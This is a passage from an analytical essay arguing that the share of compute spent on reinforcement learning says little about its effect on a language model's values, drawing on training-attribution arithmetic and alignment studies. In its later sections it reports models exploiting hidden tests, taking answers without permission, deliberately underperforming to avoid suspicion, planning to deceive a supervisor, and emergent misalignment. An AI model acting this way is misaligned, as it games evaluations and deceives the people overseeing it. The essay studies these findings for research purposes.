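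This gives a rough ceiling on how far each weight can move, namely the number of steps times the average learning rate. Suppose that the example run has average rates of 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 10⁻⁶ in RL:

Pretraining: 10⁶ × 10⁻⁴ = 100

RL: 4×10⁴ × 10⁻⁶ = 0.04

The ratio is 2,500 to 1, so RL accounts for 0.04% of the total. That happens to be fairly close to Byrnes's figure, but the calculation did not use information. Replacing the grader with a coin toss would not change either ceiling, although RL would then teach the model nothing useful.

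The inference fails badly when the learning rates are equal, which is the case in which Byrnes expected it to hold. The ratio of the ceilings is then the ratio of steps, 25 to 1, so RL's share is about 4%, nearly 400 times his estimate. The share falls to near 0.01% only because RL's learning rate is much lower than pretraining's.

Real weights move much less than these ceilings because successive steps partly cancel. If each step went up or down at random, the typical movement would grow with the square root of the number of steps, reaching 0.1 in pretraining and 0.0002 in RL, a ratio of 500 to 1. Real training falls somewhere between steps that all go in the same direction and steps that go in random directions, and pretraining and RL may fall at different points in that range.

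One of Byrnes's readers objected to the inference for another reason. RL reinforces every token of a successful episode, so the reader assumed that a token of RL moves the weights about as much as a token of pretraining. The reader withdrew most of the objection after realising that Byrnes was probably comparing a whole RL episode with a single pretraining token, but still thought counting per token was somewhat more natural.

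In the example run, the ratio is 5 to 1 if every token moves the weights equally, and 50,000 to 1 if every graded outcome does. With Adam, neither assumption is quite right, because doubling the number of tokens or episodes in a batch makes the gradient less noisy but doesn't double the step. Movement therefore depends on the number of updates, which developers can change without changing the data.

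### Equivalent models at different distances

Even an exact measurement of distance would depend on which of many equivalent sets of weights a model has. For example, a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another will multiply it by 6 whether the weights are 2 and 3 or 20 and 0.3.

Suppose pretraining moves the first version's weights from 1 and 1 to 2 and 3, a distance of 2.24. RL then raises the second weight to 3.3, a distance of 0.3, so the ratio is about 7 to 1. Multiplying the first weight by 10 and dividing the second by 10 throughout doesn't change the function the network computes at any stage. But pretraining now moves the weights from 10 and 0.1 to 20 and 0.3, a distance of 10, and RL moves them 0.03, so the ratio is 333 to 1.

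Large language models allow similar changes. Zeng and colleagues list several that someone could use to disguise a copied model. In the attention mechanism, one can multiply a matrix by almost any other matrix and cancel the effect in the matrix it is paired with. One can also shuffle the units in a layer, along with their connections. Either change can rotate the weights by a large angle without changing the model's outputs.

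Developers don't normally do this in the middle of a run, so one could argue that only the weights they actually trained matter. The ratio is then a definite number for a given run, but it still isn't a property of what the model does, since another model with identical behaviour at every stage could have a very different ratio.

### Equal distances with different effects

How far a model's weights move is a poor guide to how its behaviour changes, and the clearest evidence comes from moving them at random. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) tested many copies of a trained model, each with a little random noise added to every weight. In large models, a substantial fraction of the copies did better than the original at a given task, but those that improved most at one task tended to get worse at others.

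Those copies were all almost the same distance from the original. Adding noise of typical size 0.005 to a model with 7.6 billion weights moves it about 436 units, and the random differences average out over so many weights that nearly every copy is within 0.01 of that figure. So some models at this distance are better at mathematics and others are worse. The noise is also 25 times the size of the random-walk estimate for RL in the example run, so a larger movement does not necessarily change behaviour more thoroughly than RL does.

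Byrnes also cites an experiment in which Gan and Isola kept the 50 copies that scored best on a task's training examples and had them vote on each new answer. On models with up to 8 billion parameters, this mostly matched or beat standard RL methods that used the same amount of training compute. The comparison somewhat favours voting, which takes 50 times as much compute to answer a question, and part of the improvement came from better formatting of answers. The result still suggests that many small changes to a well-pretrained model's weights are useful. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) connects this with evidence that only a few directions in weight space matter for a task, in which case simple scores are enough to guide a search.

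If useful changes are so close, a small change to the weights in the right direction can alter behaviour more than a large one in another direction. In their experiments on forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues found that some networks kept their old abilities after large changes to their weights, while others lost them after small ones.

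## Why the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the pretraining before it

Measuring exactly how far each stage of training moved a model would still not show how much of the finished model is due to each stage. The ratio argument's third premise requires dividing the model into such shares, but causes have shares only when their effects add together. A rectangle 2 metres wide and 8 metres long has an area of 16 square metres, but no particular number of those square metres is due to the length, because a length with no width has no area.

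### Causes that cannot be given shares

The geneticist Lewontin made the best-known argument on this point in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974). If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can fairly measure their contributions by counting the bricks each one laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin argued that, for the same reason, nobody can sensibly attribute so many inches of a man's height to his genes and the rest to his upbringing.

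Some pairs of causes can be compared as a ratio. In *Apportioning causal responsibility*, an essay from 1988, the philosopher Sober (2010) asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Classical physics has a law for each force, so a physicist can calculate the two separately and add them. If gravity pulls with 3 newtons and electricity with 1 newton in the same direction, gravity is responsible for three-quarters of the acceleration. Switching off the electricity would leave gravity's 3 newtons unchanged. Nobody can calculate the effect of an RL run separately like this, because it depends on the model the run starts from.

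Geneticists often ask about a population instead of one individual. They use analysis of variance to estimate how much of the difference in height among many people is associated with differences in their genes, and how much with differences in their environments. Researchers could do the same with a collection of language models. Lewontin objected that the result describes only the population sampled. For example, among the OpenAI models reportedly built on GPT-4o, pretraining accounts for none of the differences in ability because they all had the same pretraining, but none of them could write a sentence without it.

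Later writers have defended some numerical comparisons. In Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, the philosopher Robert Northcott describes it as widely accepted that neither genes nor environment deserves particular credit for one individual's trait. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, disputes this. He agrees that analysis of variance is a poor measure of causes, and proposes another:

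strength of a cause = E(C₁ and W) − E(C₀ and W)

E is the size of the effect, C₁ is the cause as it actually was, C₀ is an alternative cause, and W is everything else, which stays the same. In his invented example, a genetically modified plant grows to 85 units with expensive fertiliser and 55 with average fertiliser, so the expensive fertiliser has a strength of 30. A normal plant with the expensive fertiliser reaches 80, so the genetic modification has a strength of 5.

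These numbers are meaningful, but they depend on the alternative chosen for comparison. If we compare the plant first with having no fertiliser, water or soil, and then with having no genes, the height is zero in both alternatives, so each cause gets credit for all 85 units. Northcott accepts that no single division of the credit is correct. His measure suits RL well in one respect, because the difference between a particular base model and the same model after a particular RL run is a definite quantity, which a developer deciding whether to pay for the run would want to know. But that difference isn't a share of the finished model, and it may be quite different for another base model.

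### A scaling law for chess

Lewontin wanted geneticists to study the norm of reaction, a table that gives the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. The counterpart for language models is a set of training runs that vary both pretraining and RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* describes such a set. It uses chess because small models can learn the game with little compute and software can check every move.

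The researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human chess games played online. Each move took four tokens, from a vocabulary of 81. Supervised fine-tuning then taught the models to write out several possible continuations of a game before choosing a move. In RL, the models solved chess puzzles and received a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution, and 0 otherwise. For the main analysis, the researchers took models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, at different points in their pretraining, and gave each the same fine-tuning and then a long run of RL. This made 36 combinations in all.

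One formula fits the results:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the fraction of moderately hard puzzles that the model solves on its first try. L is its pretraining loss, measured on human games it had not seen, and f is a curve that rises as the loss falls. C_RL is the compute used for RL, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount, 10²⁰ FLOPs. The bracket is the number of tenfold steps from C_ref to C_RL, so it is 0 at 10²⁰ FLOPs and −1 at 10¹⁹. The gain in R from each tenfold increase in RL compute is g, which depends on the number of parameters, N, and the number of pretraining tokens, T.

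f(L) is the success rate of a model that has already had 10²⁰ FLOPs of RL, so the two terms don't separate pretraining's contribution from RL's. If such a model solves 40% of the puzzles and g is 5 percentage points, the first term is 40 points and the second is 0 when the reference is 10²⁰ FLOPs. Moving the reference to 10¹⁸ FLOPs changes the terms to 30 and 10 points without changing the model or the predictions.

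The gain in success rate from a tenfold increase in RL compute, g, rose with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84 (1 would be a perfect straight line). This is an interaction: the effect of one training stage depends on how much of the other there was. If the stages worked independently, g would be the same for every model. Model size mattered too, but less. When the researchers refitted the formula four times, leaving out one model size each time, a tenfold increase in pretraining tokens raised g by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points.

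Suppose that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 4 points for a model pretrained on 1 billion tokens, and 5.7 points for one of the same size pretrained on 10 billion. A hundredfold increase then adds 8 points to the first model and 11.4 to the second, even though RL makes up a smaller share of the second model's training. Inferring RL's effect on puzzle-solving from its share of training would therefore rank the two models in the wrong order.

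The researchers found a similar pattern in text. They pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical, and saved it at 14 points. They gave each saved version the same fine-tuning on worked solutions, followed by RL on about 25,000 mathematics problems. Versions with a lower pretraining loss again did better after RL, and the gain from extra RL compute rose almost linearly with the logarithm of pretraining tokens. Because they used only one model size, they couldn't test the part of the formula that depends on size.

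The formula is a local approximation, because success can't keep rising by a fixed amount with every tenfold increase in compute. The researchers expect each curve to flatten near a ceiling, which can hide the interaction. On the easiest puzzles, the larger and longer-pretrained models soon had little left to gain, so extra RL compute raised their scores less than those of some weaker models. The estimates of g are also noisier than those of f. When the researchers predicted the 680-million-parameter models from the three smaller sizes, the typical error was 4.8 percentage points, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 for the other sizes. They warn that the numbers shouldn't carry over to large language models, because chess has a tiny vocabulary, exact grading and no need for knowledge of the world. The existence of an interaction is more likely to carry over than its size.

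### How to spend compute and how to assign credit

A developer can use the same formula to decide how to divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and RL. For each model size and total budget, the researchers predicted the success rate for about 400 possible splits and chose the one with the highest predicted rate. RL's share of the compute in these best splits rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million.

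At least one ratio between pretraining and RL is therefore meaningful, because both amounts are measured in FLOPs and come from the same budget, and there is a clear standard for judging which split is better. The best split isn't sharply defined, though, because success changes little around the optimum. It also depends on whether the developer wants a model that solves puzzles reliably or one that occasionally finds a hard solution. If the model gets sixteen tries at each puzzle and needs only one success, RL helps much less, and extra pretraining is often the better use of compute.

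A best share of 28% doesn't mean that RL is responsible for 28% of the result. At the best split, the last unit of compute spent on each stage brings the same improvement, since otherwise the developer could do better by moving some compute from one stage to the other. But the improvements from earlier units can differ between the stages. Suppose that successive units of pretraining add 50, 10, 2 and 1 points to a model's score, and successive units of RL add 4, 3, 2 and 1, regardless of how much compute the other stage gets. A developer with six units gets the highest score by spending three on each stage. The last unit of each adds 2 points, but pretraining adds 62 points in total and RL adds 9, even though each uses half the compute.

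In that example, each stage at least has a definite contribution, because the gains add. When the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the pretraining before it, the total contribution of each stage is also unclear.

### Dividing one success between two stages

Suppose an untrained network succeeds at a task 0% of the time, the base model 0.1% and the finished model 90%. Suppose also that RL without pretraining would achieve nothing. There are at least three reasonable ways to divide the credit for the 90%.

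| Rule | Pretraining | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Credit each gain to the stage in which it happened | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Average over both orders of counting | 50% | 50% |
| Compare logarithms of the success rate | 97% | 3% |

The first rule credits each stage of training with the rise in success during that stage, which was 0.1 points for pretraining and 89.9 points for RL. This suits someone who already has the base model and is deciding whether RL is worth its cost. But it gives pretraining almost no credit, even though the model would have had no success without it.

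The second rule is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. It averages what each cause adds over every order in which the causes could be counted. If pretraining is counted first, it adds 0.1 points and RL adds 89.9. If RL is counted first, RL adds nothing and pretraining adds all 90. The averages are 45.05 points for pretraining and 44.95 for RL. Only the order of counting changes, so the finished model succeeds 90% of the time in both cases. Doing RL before pretraining would produce a different model.

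Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with four attractive properties: the credits add up to the total, causes that play identical roles get equal credit, a cause that never makes a difference gets none, and credits for two separate tasks can be added together. The credits still depend on what counts as one cause. Suppose someone divides pretraining into two halves, neither of which is useful without the other. There are now three causes, all needed for success, and each gets about a third of the credit. Pretraining's share has risen from a half to two-thirds only because it is now counted as two causes.

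Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, but the resulting shares depend on the starting value or unit chosen. Byrnes's calculation in bits of selection gives pretraining 322 bits and RL 10, so pretraining's share is 97%. Because zero has no logarithm, the calculation replaces the 0% chance at the start with 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If the starting chance were 10⁻²⁰, pretraining's share would be 85%. The rectangle has the same problem. Its width and length in metres are 2 and 8, whose base-2 logarithms are 1 and 3, so the length gets 75% of the credit. In half-metres, the sides are 4 and 16 and the logarithms are 2 and 4, so the length gets 67%.

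Combining logarithms with Shapley's averaging gives pretraining 98.5% of the credit. Northcott's measure, which here compares each stage with its absence, gives pretraining 90 points and RL 89.9, which add up to almost twice the total. All these answers rest on the same four facts: the success rates with neither stage, with each alone and with both. Measuring those rates more accurately would not help in choosing between the rules. Courts meet a similar difficulty when they divide responsibility for a harm, and Strassfeld's *Causal Comparisons* starts from the several things it can mean to say that one cause was more important than another.

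### What the starting model makes possible

The assumption that RL alone would achieve nothing is an extreme case of something researchers have studied in more detail. RL can reinforce only what the model produces, so the probability that the base model gives to good answers matters more than its average quality as a predictor. Chen and colleagues, in *The Coverage Principle*, express this with a quantity they call the coverage profile:

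Cov_N = the probability that π(y) / π̂(y) ≥ N

Here y is a response drawn from the training data for a given prompt, π(y) is its probability in the data, and π̂(y) is its probability under the model. Cov_N is the fraction of such responses whose probability under the model is at most 1/N of their probability in the data, and lower values are better.

Two models can have the same pretraining loss but differ greatly in coverage, meaning how much probability they give to good responses. Suppose one model makes every good response 4 times rarer than it is in the data, while another gets 98% of them about right but makes the remaining 2% rarer by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Both have an average loss about 2 bits per response above the minimum possible. With a thousand tries, the first model can produce nearly anything that is reasonably common in the data, while the second will almost certainly never produce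 the missing 2%. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for success when a model makes N attempts and keeps the best. The theory is less complete for RL, though they note that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary there too.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* tests the idea by changing the starting probability and keeping the RL the same. Models were rewarded only for producing the whole of a particular film quotation. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, produced it 0.5% of the time before RL and 10% afterwards. When fine-tuning first raised the starting rate to 14%, the same RL raised it to 99%. The larger Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples, before or after RL, but when fine-tuning first raised its starting rate to 43%, it reached 100% after RL.

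A small difference at the start can matter this much because RL improves a model by comparing its attempts. If a developer samples eight attempts at a time, a model with a 0.5% success rate has about a 4% chance of succeeding at least once, while one with a 3.5% rate has about a 25% chance. Training on each success makes the next one more likely, so the second model's lead soon grows.

Partial credit can make up for a weak starting model. The same researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one hard competition problem, which it solved 4% of the time. Rewarding the correct final answer raised this to 10%. When another language model also gave credit for each of five intermediate steps, the rate rose to 92%. But partial credit was not enough for a version that the researchers had trained to avoid the correct answer. That version learned to earn credit for some steps but still never gave the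 right answer. The effect of RL thus depends on the starting model and the grading together, which makes a fixed share even less plausible.

The starting model can determine whether RL helps or harms. In the same study, the researchers trained models with random rewards, which contain no information about the task. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on 100 mathematics problems improved its scores on mathematics tests. Similar training lowered the score of a fine-tuned version of OLMo 3 on the GSM8K word problems from 86% to about 32%. The researchers think random rewards on a narrow set of problems strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, and Qwen already tended to use good approaches in mathematics.

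*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) shows how much pretraining can achieve without visible improvement. The models had to tell whether a string of binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones. A quarter of the training examples showed the working digit by digit, and the rest gave only the answer. With 50 digits, a model that always chose its most likely next token still did no better than guessing after about 10 million examples. RL then raised its accuracy to 100% with a tiny fraction as many examples.

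The model had already learned the method in pretraining. It wrote out its working in a quarter of its sampled responses, and all of those were correct. In the rest it guessed, and half of the guesses were correct. Suppose that RL keeps only the correct responses and trains the model on them. It keeps every response with working but only half of the guesses, so the share with working rises from 25% to 40%. The odds of the model showing its working double with each round, from 1:3 to 2:3, then 4:3 and 8:3. After a few rounds, the model nearly always shows its working and gets the right answer.

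If we looked only at accuracy, we would credit RL with the whole improvement, even though RL only had to make the model use an existing method more often. The model still needed to have that method before RL began. When Tsilivis and colleagues started RL too early in pretraining, the model sometimes learned to write longer answers without learning to get them right.

### Whether RL amplifies or discovers

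That example supports the view that RL only amplifies what a base model can already do. Yang Yue and colleagues defended this view in 2025, and a paper on a method called ProRL challenged it the same year. These are the conflicting results Byrnes mentioned on whether a base model, given enough tries, can match an RL-trained one. Later experiments suggest that RL both amplifies existing abilities and adds new ones.

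In the chess models, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured on easy puzzles. On hard ones, it often raised correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three. It also strengthened wrong moves on hard puzzles, which helps to explain why success on the first try rose while success within sixteen tries barely changed in the larger models. The amount by which RL sharpened the model's earlier preferences varied a lot from position to position.

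Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) provide stronger evidence of discovery in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They invented a small language of 20 symbols, with rules for expanding a symbol into a string and contracting the string back. A model learned the rules in pretraining from random sequences of single steps. In RL, it had to reduce a long string to one symbol, and only the final symbol counted. On the harder problems, the step-by-step solution exceeded the length limit, so the model needed shortcuts.

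The base model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 tries at each. After RL, the model could solve such problems within 16 tries. During RL, it first became better at single steps and then began to combine them. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model could rewrite "bae" as "a" directly. Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step against the rules, and found that RL increasingly favoured valid shortcuts. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts also produced many shortcuts, but most broke the rules. That method copies everything in a successful attempt, including mistakes that happened not to matter. RL also learns from failures, so it discourages steps that are more common in failed attempts.

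A second experiment used RL to train Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, to simplify logic circuits. Before RL, the model rarely solved circuits that required shortcuts, even with 1,024 tries. After RL, with 16 tries, it solved 27 of 40 circuits in the easiest group that required shortcuts and 4 of 40 in the hardest. It also correctly applied one kind of shortcut that the training had never required, in seven of the nine test circuits where the researchers looked for it.

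Part of the dispute is about the definitions of "discover" and "amplify". A language model gives every string of tokens some probability, however small, so nothing it learns to write was strictly impossible before. But a solution with a probability of one in a million has only about a 0.1% chance of appearing in 1,024 tries, so if RL makes it common, RL could be said to have either discovered or amplified it. Researchers also disagree about what a base model can do in practice, and the answer seems to vary with the task, the length of RL and the pretraining.

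Abdulsalam and colleagues also varied the pretraining. Models developed many shortcuts during RL when their pretraining data often contained several contractions in a row. The researchers then made a control dataset with about the same proportion of contractions but fewer in a row. Models pretrained on it developed far fewer shortcuts under the same RL. The datasets differed in how the examples were arranged, which a ratio of token or FLOP counts doesn't measure.

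### Whether longer pretraining makes a model easier to change

In the chess and mathematics experiments, models with more pretraining improved faster under RL. This is some evidence that longer pretraining makes a model more responsive to RL. The failures that Tsilivis and colleagues saw when they started RL too early also suggest this.

More pretraining doesn't always help. Chen and colleagues cite five earlier papers, including one by Jacob Springer and colleagues from 2025, as evidence that a better next-token predictor doesn't guarantee better results after further training. In their own experiment on finding paths through graphs, the model's average fit to the data, as measured by the loss, kept improving during training while its coverage sometimes got worse. In those cases, a developer who watched only the loss would have trained past the best starting point for further training.

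Further training can also make a model harder to disrupt. When the film-quotation researchers gave OLMo 3 random scores on a broad range of prompts, its outputs eventually became disordered and its abilities collapsed. This happened first to the base model, then to a version with supervised fine-tuning, and last to a version that had also had preference training. Those extra stages came after pretraining, so the result doesn't show that longer pretraining protects a model in the same way.

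These experiments measure different kinds of change. A model could learn new mathematics quickly from RL but be slow to become less polite, or the reverse. Puzzle scores are therefore weak evidence of how pretraining affects RL's ability to change a model's values, or even of whether it makes them easier or harder to change. The best-pretrained chess models gained little from RL on easy puzzles because they were already close to the goal, but RL that rewards behavior contrary to a model's habits starts far from its goal.

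## Whether the size of a training stage predicts its effect on values

Byrnes thinks a language model gets some niceness from imitating people, and that the more RL from verifiable rewards a developer adds, the less of that niceness is left. When a reader objected that nobody has a reasonable bound on how fast this happens, he agreed that he couldn't derive one from first principles, but he thought existing models already provided some evidence.

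Taken literally, dilution is a formula. If P is the amount of pretraining and R the amount of RL, the remaining strength of the human prior is

P / (P + R)

Measured in FLOPs, the human prior in the example run is at 79% strength, and ten times as much RL would reduce it to 27%. Measuring in graded outcomes instead puts the same run's prior at 99.998%.

This formula works for liquids because of how they mix. A litre of water dilutes a litre of juice by the same amount whichever tap it comes from, and every sip of the mixture tastes the same. If training worked this way, the effect of RL would depend on its amount and not on what it rewarded, and it would be equally strong in every situation. Byrnes may mean only that more RL tends to make things worse, but inferring a model's values from a percentage requires the stronger claim that training works like mixing liquids.

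That stronger claim is hard to reconcile with his own observation that RL, which he estimates might supply 0.01% of the information in training, already causes obvious problems. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) collect examples of such problems in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. When the evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out about a task's secret tests. A Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

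A single drop of water is 0.01% of half a litre of juice, and nobody would taste it. If such a small share of RL visibly affects conduct, then its small size isn't reassuring. Byrnes calls this a bad sign for a future with more RL.

### Small amounts of training with broad effects

The best-known case of a small amount of training having a large effect comes from Betley and colleagues (2025). According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), they fine-tuned a safety-trained model on code with security flaws, and it then gave misaligned answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored". Marks and colleagues say that models trained this way express desires to harm humans or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, so their experiment isn't direct evidence about RL, but it shows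 that narrow training can have broad effects.

A tiny update can have wide effects. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a rank-one update, the lowest possible rank, caused broad misalignment when applied at a middle layer. The paper's own experiments show that the choice of layers to fine-tune can change how far a trait spreads.

The data need not look harmful either. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) used small datasets on subjects such as economics, musical taste and workplace policy. Models fine-tuned on them shifted ideologically on subjects the data never mentioned, and the shifts persisted when the researchers diluted the datasets with generic fine-tuning data. Good traits can spread too. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) cites work by Jagadeesh and colleagues in which training on specific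 positive traits improved behaviour across a variety of tests.

Zhang and colleagues changed the content of training while keeping the amount nearly fixed. They made two datasets from the same chemistry questions on a public question-and-answer site, one with the most upvoted answers and one with the most downvoted. Fine-tuning on either dataset caused some broad misalignment, but the downvoted answers caused more.

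Marks and colleagues report that training on the same examples of flawed code does not make a model broadly misaligned if the user's message explicitly asks for flawed code, a technique called inoculation prompting. The training runs with and without this request are almost identical in tokens, steps and FLOPs, so no ratio based on those quantities could distinguish them.

Marks and colleagues explain this with their persona account, in which training on a response makes the Assistant more like the kind of character who would have given it. Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's program is probably careless or malicious, while someone who writes flawed code on request is just following instructions. The account also explains why a model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the nineteenth century.

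This account resembles updating on evidence, which has a simple formula. For two possible characters, A and B, each training example changes the odds between them:

new odds of A against B = old odds × p(response | A) / p(response | B)

Suppose that a malicious character starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 against an honest one, and is ten times as likely to write a given piece of flawed code. Three examples make the odds even, and six make them 1,000 to 1 in favour of malice. If the user asked for the flaws, both characters would be equally likely to write them, so even a million examples would leave the odds unchanged. Real training follows this rule only roughly. But if it works at all like this, the number of examples is a poor guide to their effect on character, which depends mainly on what the examples imply.

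Similar effects occur in RL. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which had learned to cheat in the company's production RL environments also misbehaved in other ways. Højmark and colleagues, who cite this result, suggest that such models come to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task properly. They add that inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions allow the cheating, reduces the problem but doesn't always prevent unwanted generalisation. The effect of rewarding a cheat therefore depends partly on whether the instructions allowed it, a factor separate from the amount of RL.

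### How much of pretraining's influence survives

Even if small amounts of later training can change a model's character, the evidence is mixed on whether the influence of pretraining disappears easily.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, and varied only the text about AI. One model also got synthetic documents, about 1% of its training data, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and behave well. Another got the same amount of text about AI systems behaving badly. For a third, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, and replaced it with other text. They then gave every model thousands of hypothetical dilemmas, each with two options, one of them misaligned.

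| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, familiar scenarios | Misaligned choices, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The familiar scenarios are those the synthetic documents covered. Adding 1% of good examples had a much larger effect than adding the same amount of bad examples or removing 9% of the data.

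Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. So pretraining's influence lasted through this post-training. But the model trained on text about bad behaviour now did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because post-training can more easily correct behaviour that a model already represents well.

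Timing also mattered. Some models saw good examples only in a final stretch of 1 billion tokens, half of them synthetic. After post-training, they chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for models that had seen about ten times as many good examples throughout training. The models were small, the tests were multiple choice, and Tice and colleagues did not try RL from verifiable rewards.

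OpenAI did try it on a larger scale in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026. Researchers took a pretrained model the size of o4-mini and trained copies on about 340 million tokens of the same documents, either the good ones or the bad ones. A third copy got neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

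On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models still ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. On most tests of ordinary conversation, the model trained on good documents and the model trained on bad ones scored about the same, and at least as well as the model trained on neither. On tests of the models as agents, the average scores of all three were indistinguishable. Further RL had more effect than the documents on both the conversation and agent tests.

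This result is fairly strong evidence against assuming that pretraining's influence always lasts. The documents' effect survived on questions like those in the documents but faded elsewhere. Dilution could explain the fading, since a few hundred million tokens may have been too small a share of a large model's training to survive so much RL, but it does not readily explain why the fading was uneven. Alignment scores also improved as RL went on, on every conversation test except one about blackmail. Dilution would not predict this improvement, and none of the RL was meant to make the model safer.

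*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether the amount of later training matters. It studies reward models, which score answers in RL from human feedback. In earlier work, members of the group had reward models score every possible one-word answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom".

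Christian and colleagues found the same tendency across ten leading reward models. Those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The difference was already present in the next-token probabilities of the pretrained models.

They then trained their own reward models on between 13,000 and 106,000 preference pairs. The gap between Llama and Gemma shrank with more pairs, and about 100,000 largely removed it for these two kinds of words. This supports the idea that the amount of training matters. But reward models built on Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs. A wide gap also remained between another group's Llama and Gemma models after more than 630,000 pairs, although that group used a method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities.

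The course of training doesn't look like dilution either. Pretraining data outweighs preference data by many orders of magnitude, so the formula predicts that the gap would hardly change. In a run on 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed gradually for about the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. These experiments also make the two stages harder to separate, because a reward model that inherits preferences from its pretraining can pass them on to the models it scores during RL.

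### What can be said for the ratio

The amount of training helps predict its effect on values when everything else stays the same, as when comparing shorter and longer runs of the same RL. Zhang and colleagues found that, in most cases, models that fit a given harmful dataset more closely were also more broadly misaligned.

The ratio could also be somewhat informative when comparing models from different developers, if they mostly use RL for similar purposes. Much of the recent growth in RL has been in coding and mathematics, where a program checks the result and a model can sometimes score higher by cheating. Someone who knew nothing else about a model could then treat a large amount of RL as weak evidence that it tends to exploit graders. Anthropic's *persona selection model* leaves open whether post-training also gives models goals of their own, separate from those of the characters they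 simulate. If it does, more post-training would be a reason for more concern. But the amount of training would lose most of its value as evidence once one knew what the RL rewarded and how the model behaved afterwards.

Byrnes offers a different kind of support, based on how readable models' reasoning is. He compares a teenager starting number theory with the same person many years later as a research mathematician. The teenager could not understand the mathematician's notes, even the parts in ordinary words. People can still mostly follow what models write after RL, so Byrnes concludes that RL has changed the models much less than those years of study changed the mathematician.

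One reader replied that experts often say an insight begins with a hunch they can't put into words, yet their notes are readable. Text is also a language model's main way of carrying results from one step to the next, which is a further reason for its writing to stay normal. Its habits of judgement could change a lot between those steps without making the text strange. Another reader suggested that human language might be an efficient medium for reasoning, in which case even very heavy RL would create little pressure to replace it.

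Byrnes thinks both sides can be right. He says RL may have given models some new ways of thinking, but it can't have transformed them completely when their reasoning is still readable. That seems a fair reading of the evidence if the only alternative is complete transformation.

Smaller changes can happen without showing in what a model writes. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs of awareness of a grader even though neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so this hidden reasoning affected what the model did.

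Readable reasoning can also include plans to do something wrong. Højmark and colleagues reproduce a trace in which a late version of OpenAI's o3 plans to make a promise and break it. The model wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor," and then went ahead. Although they picked this example because it was striking, it shows that a model can keep human language and concepts without keeping the values people want, so readable reasoning is better evidence about how a model thinks than about what it will choose.

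### Crossing models with training data

Researchers can study where a trait comes from without measuring the size of either training stage. For example, they can take several pretrained models, give copies of each different kinds of further training, and see whether the trait varies with the pretrained model or with the further training.

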